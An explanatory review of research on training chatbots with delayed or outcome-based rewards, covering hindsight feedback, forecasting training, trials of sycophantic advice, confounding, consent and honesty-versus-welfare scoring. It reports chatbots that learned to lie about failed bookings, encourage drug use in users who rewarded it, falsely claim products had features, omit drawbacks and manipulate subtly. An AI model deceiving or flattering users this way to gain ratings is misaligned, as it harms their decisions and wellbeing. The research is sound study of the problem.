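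In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

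Most real users would presumably object to such encouragement, so the researchers also ran versions in which only some simulated users rewarded it. Even when only 2 per cent did, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them. The formula for the best policy helps to explain why the other 98 per cent did not prevent this. Training adjusts the odds of replies to each prompt separately, so if a prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, other users' disapproval has little effect on the reply.

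Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and admit that some of the settings are unrealistic, so their experiments show what this kind of reward can teach a model, but not how often that happens in real products. The effect also depends on which outcome the developer chooses to record. In the booking example, the lie would have received no reward if the developer had recorded whether the user ended up with a ticket.

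Waiting a little longer is not enough either. In a third setting, the chatbot advised users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the chatbot more highly for the rest of the conversation. These ratings came after the user had acted but before the harm, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

### Rating a reply in hindsight

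People who rate a reply as soon as they read it have to guess how useful it will be, and the reply itself can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose hindsight feedback, in which raters see the consequences before they rate the reply.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A set with 8K would be worth 0.8 to the shopper and a set without it −1, and a particular set has a 10 per cent chance of having 8K. Buying it is worth 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 1, or −0.82, on average. If a chatbot convinces the shopper that the chance is 95 per cent, the shopper will value the purchase at 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1, or 0.71. Training on the shopper's immediate rating rewards the chatbot for creating that belief.

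With hindsight feedback, the shopper gives a rating after learning whether the set has 8K. A false claim may still persuade someone to buy, but it no longer makes the purchase look good. Because real consequences can be slow or harmful, Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the shopper's decision and what followed. The simulation may contain mistakes, but it doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot cannot raise its score by making them more positive.

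The main experiment simulated a shop where the chatbot could see every product's price and features but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers defined the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest was $400 gave a utility of 0.8.

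When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers became more satisfied while their true utility fell below zero. In one example, it replied to a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The model trained with hindsight replied that none had it.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of model on 200 people. Participants gave one rating right after deciding whether to buy and another after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

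| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second model. Hindsight training also carried over somewhat to other tasks. On a separate benchmark, the sycophancy rate was 68.5 per cent for the original model, 70.0 per cent after training on immediate ratings and 66.7 per cent after training with hindsight.

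A shop is an easy case because a list of features settles whether the purchase was good. Colin might immediately rate "two days made no difference" highly, but the consequence might not appear until his next dog starts vomiting, perhaps years later, and he waits again. A simulation could include a second dog, but its designer would have to decide how likely that is and how Colin would react. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

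### Training on events that have resolved

Forecasts are easier to score because their outcomes eventually become known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on about 10,000 real forecasting questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. Several later projects have built on the idea.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoided waiting for outcomes by training on the recent past. They froze a collection of news articles at a set date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. The model, Qwen3-32B, saw only articles published before that date and gave a probability. A second model, which could read later articles but not the forecasts, determined what had happened. The reward was the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. All the events happened after Qwen's original training data ended, so it could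 not have memorised the answers.

After training on 5,120 such questions, the model answered 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25, so the original model did barely better than that. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from about 22 to 10 percentage points. A model seven times larger, without this training, scored 0.211.

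Turtel and colleagues supplied the articles, but newer systems also learn to search for evidence. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained such a system on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent, and it made 2.25 searches per forecast instead of 3.8.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the model forecast each event on several dates, using only the news available on each date, and scored every forecast against the eventual outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On new questions, many with more than two possible answers, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771. The model got better at both searching and using what it found.

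Ye and colleagues also found that a routine step in training can undo the benefit of an honest scoring rule. The common version of the group-based method described earlier divides each reply's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If q(k) is the probability that the evidence supports for outcome k, this division moves the training target to

q̃(k) ∝ q(k) / σ(k)

where σ(k) is how widely the scores vary within the group when k happens. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ.) Suppose the right probability of "yes" is 70 per cent and the model's forecasts cluster around that value. Under the Brier score, their scores vary about 2.3 times as much when the answer is "no" as when it is "yes". The division therefore gives too little weight to the times when the answer was "no", and the target rises to about 84 per cent. In the experiments, dividing by the standard deviation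 made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's favourite answer was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed it.

Rewards based on known outcomes could help when a chatbot comforts someone with a prediction. If it tells an owner that a dog will probably survive an operation, the clinic's records will eventually show how often such dogs survived. The records would not show whether the owner found the reply kind or coped better because of it, so researchers have to follow owners to find out.

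### What sycophantic advice does to people

*ELEPHANT* measured how often chatbots validate users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which had the same lead researcher, examined how sycophancy affects them. Its three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, compared advice that endorsed people's behaviour in a conflict with advice that criticised it. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as a person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

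After the real conversations, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic advice.

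Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to use the model again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the advice that made people less willing to apologise.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone. Replies that endorsed participants' behaviour had the same effect on how participants judged themselves, whether the tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. A phrase penalty that made sycophantic advice sound cooler might therefore not change its effect on people.

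The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of endorsement from the effect of criticism. They also measured intentions shortly after a conversation, not what people did later. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed the first problem and part of the second in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The team, which includes the researchers who trained the warm models, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

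People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different.

Other trials have also found clear effects on attitudes but little or no lasting effect on well-being. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 76 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Their well-being was no better than that of the hobby group, and it had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation.

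Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. About 2,000 people each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4. Users also became sadder at the end of their conversations over the four weeks, especially with those versions. Four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to psychological or social health. A reward based on first impressions would therefore have overstated how much people would enjoy the relationship-seeking versions in the long run.

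### Which outcomes can serve as a reward

Training needs a score for each reply, and it needs tens of thousands of scores. Few of these outcomes can supply them.

| Outcome | When it is known | Reward or test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a product has the required feature | As soon as someone checks | Reward |
| Whether a forecast event happened | Days to weeks later | Reward, over many forecasts |
| The same user's rating once the result is known | After the result | Reward, if the result comes soon or a simulation is good enough |
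| Whether the user apologises | After the conversation | Test, because an apology isn't always due |
| Satisfaction with social life | Weeks later | Test |
| Well-being | Weeks to months later | Test |

The last two can only be tests because they show up as small differences between groups. Ibrahim and colleagues found a gap in social satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that size, a developer needs about 400 people for each version of the model. That is feasible for comparing two finished models before a release, but not for scoring the replies in a single training run, which may number roughly 100,000.

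Any apology is visible in the letter itself, so a developer could easily reward it. The participants who imagined a dispute were in the wrong, according to Reddit users, which makes more apologies look like an improvement. But many people who ask a chatbot about a conflict have done nothing wrong, and a model rewarded for every apology would learn to persuade them that they had.

### Delay, luck and scarce data

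In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of forecasting systems, Xu (2026) describes rewards based on the outcomes of events as sparse and delayed. Training on the recent past, as Turtel and colleagues did, removes the delay, and generated questions and repeated forecasts provide more data.

These remedies work for forecasts because the event usually doesn't depend on what the model said. An election has the same result whatever probability a chatbot gave it, so a developer can score a new forecast against an old election. Likewise, no reply to Colin can change whether an earlier operation would have saved his dog. But advice can change what the user does. If a user apologised after an old reply, the developer can't tell from the record what the same user would have done after a new one, and has to try the new reply on somebody or simulate the person.

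Individual outcomes also involve luck. Something with a 70 per cent chance of happening fails to happen three times in ten, so a good forecast can score worse than a reckless one. A proper scoring rule corrects for this only on average. Xu warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to reason its way towards whatever happened. A model trained too many times on too few events may also begin to give probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such extremes as a sign that the model isn't weighing evidence properly, and suggests stopping the training early.

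### Confounding

When a bereaved user is still unhappy a month after a conversation, the chatbot may not be the cause. Grieving people receive more comforting replies than other users, and they are sadder afterwards because of their loss. A reward that only compared users' later well-being after comforting replies and after other replies would teach the model to stop comforting people.

Such a comparison can be misleading. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who followed the chatbot's advice had larger gains in well-being than those who did not, but the gains associated with following advice were at least as large among people who had only discussed hobbies. The followers may simply have been more motivated, or more inclined to report good news. In a four-week trial of 981 people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that heavier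 users were lonelier, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more.

Random assignment solves this problem. If chance decides which of two honest replies a user receives, a later difference between the groups must come from the replies or from luck. A comparison group is also needed to separate the effect of a reply from changes that would have happened anyway. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who sought advice from a chatbot for five days. Several attitudes changed over that time, mostly because people used a chatbot repeatedly rather than because it was personalised. Without the unpersonalised version for comparison, these changes would have looked like effects of personalisation.

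### Privacy and consent

To learn how Colin is doing a month later, a developer would have to contact him again or search his later conversations for signs of distress. Either would intrude on someone who only asked a question about his dog. Nor should anyone randomly assign bereaved people to receive false comfort in order to measure the harm it does.

The trials used several safeguards for volunteers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes obtaining explicit consent before analysing any individual's data. Akbulut and colleagues told participants at the end which version they had used and why, and offered to delete their answers and conversations. Luettgau and colleagues screened every message before participants saw it. Without that filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

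Such safeguards work better for a test than for a reward. A researcher can delete a participant's records and repeat the analysis, but a developer can't easily remove the records' influence from a model already trained on them. Volunteers may also differ from people who would refuse, and newly grieving people seem especially likely to refuse. Simulated users avoid intruding on real people, but their reactions are only as realistic as the model that generates them.

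### Paternalism

If people like sycophantic chatbots, a developer who trains chatbots not to be sycophantic seems to be overruling their choice. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

Hindsight feedback partly answers this, because the same user makes the later judgement. In the shop experiment, people's opinion of the model trained on immediate ratings fell sharply once they knew what they had bought. Relying on the second rating respects their wishes at least as well as relying on the first. People who preferred the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

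The answer is weaker where no such reversal exists. A fall of 0.19 points in social satisfaction, with no difference in emotional well-being, is weak evidence for overriding what most people chose. Some of them may think feeling understood is worth a slightly worse social life. A developer who rewards well-being or apologies has to decide what is good for users, which is a bigger decision than rewarding honesty requires. Telling Colin that an earlier operation would have saved his dog leaves him free to decide how much blame he deserves and what to do next time.

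### When a false statement helps

A false statement can have good consequences. Colin might sleep better for months if he believed the two days made no difference, and the belief might never do any harm if he never owned another dog. The pathologist who invented a heart disease to comfort a cat's owner may well have succeeded. A reward based on well-being would teach a chatbot to tell comforting lies too.

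The developer therefore needs separate scores for honesty and welfare. The figures below are invented, with well-being on a scale from 0 to 10 and averaged over many people in Colin's position.

| Reply to Colin | Later well-being | False claims | Well-being minus 0.5 per false claim | Well-being minus 10 per false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two days made no difference." | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | −3 |
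| "An earlier operation would have saved him, though that is much clearer now than it was on the first day." | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| "Yes. An operation on the first day would have saved him." | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A reward based on well-being alone gives the false reply the highest score, and so does one that also makes a small deduction for dishonesty. A reward based on honesty alone rules out the false reply but scores the other two equally, although one is much kinder. The second reply scores highest only when the deduction is larger than any gain in well-being that a lie could bring. A developer can get the same result without choosing the size of a deduction, by discarding replies that fail a check against the vet's report and ranking the rest by their effect on people. The check must be accurate, or it will also discard true replies that comfort people like Ruth.

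Keeping the scores separate also protects honest replies that turn out badly. Suppose a vet's figures give a dog a 90 per cent chance of surviving an operation, a chatbot passes this on to the owner, and the dog dies. The owner's well-being a month later will probably be low, and the forecast will lose points under any scoring rule. The reply was still honest, and about ninety of a hundred such dogs should survive.
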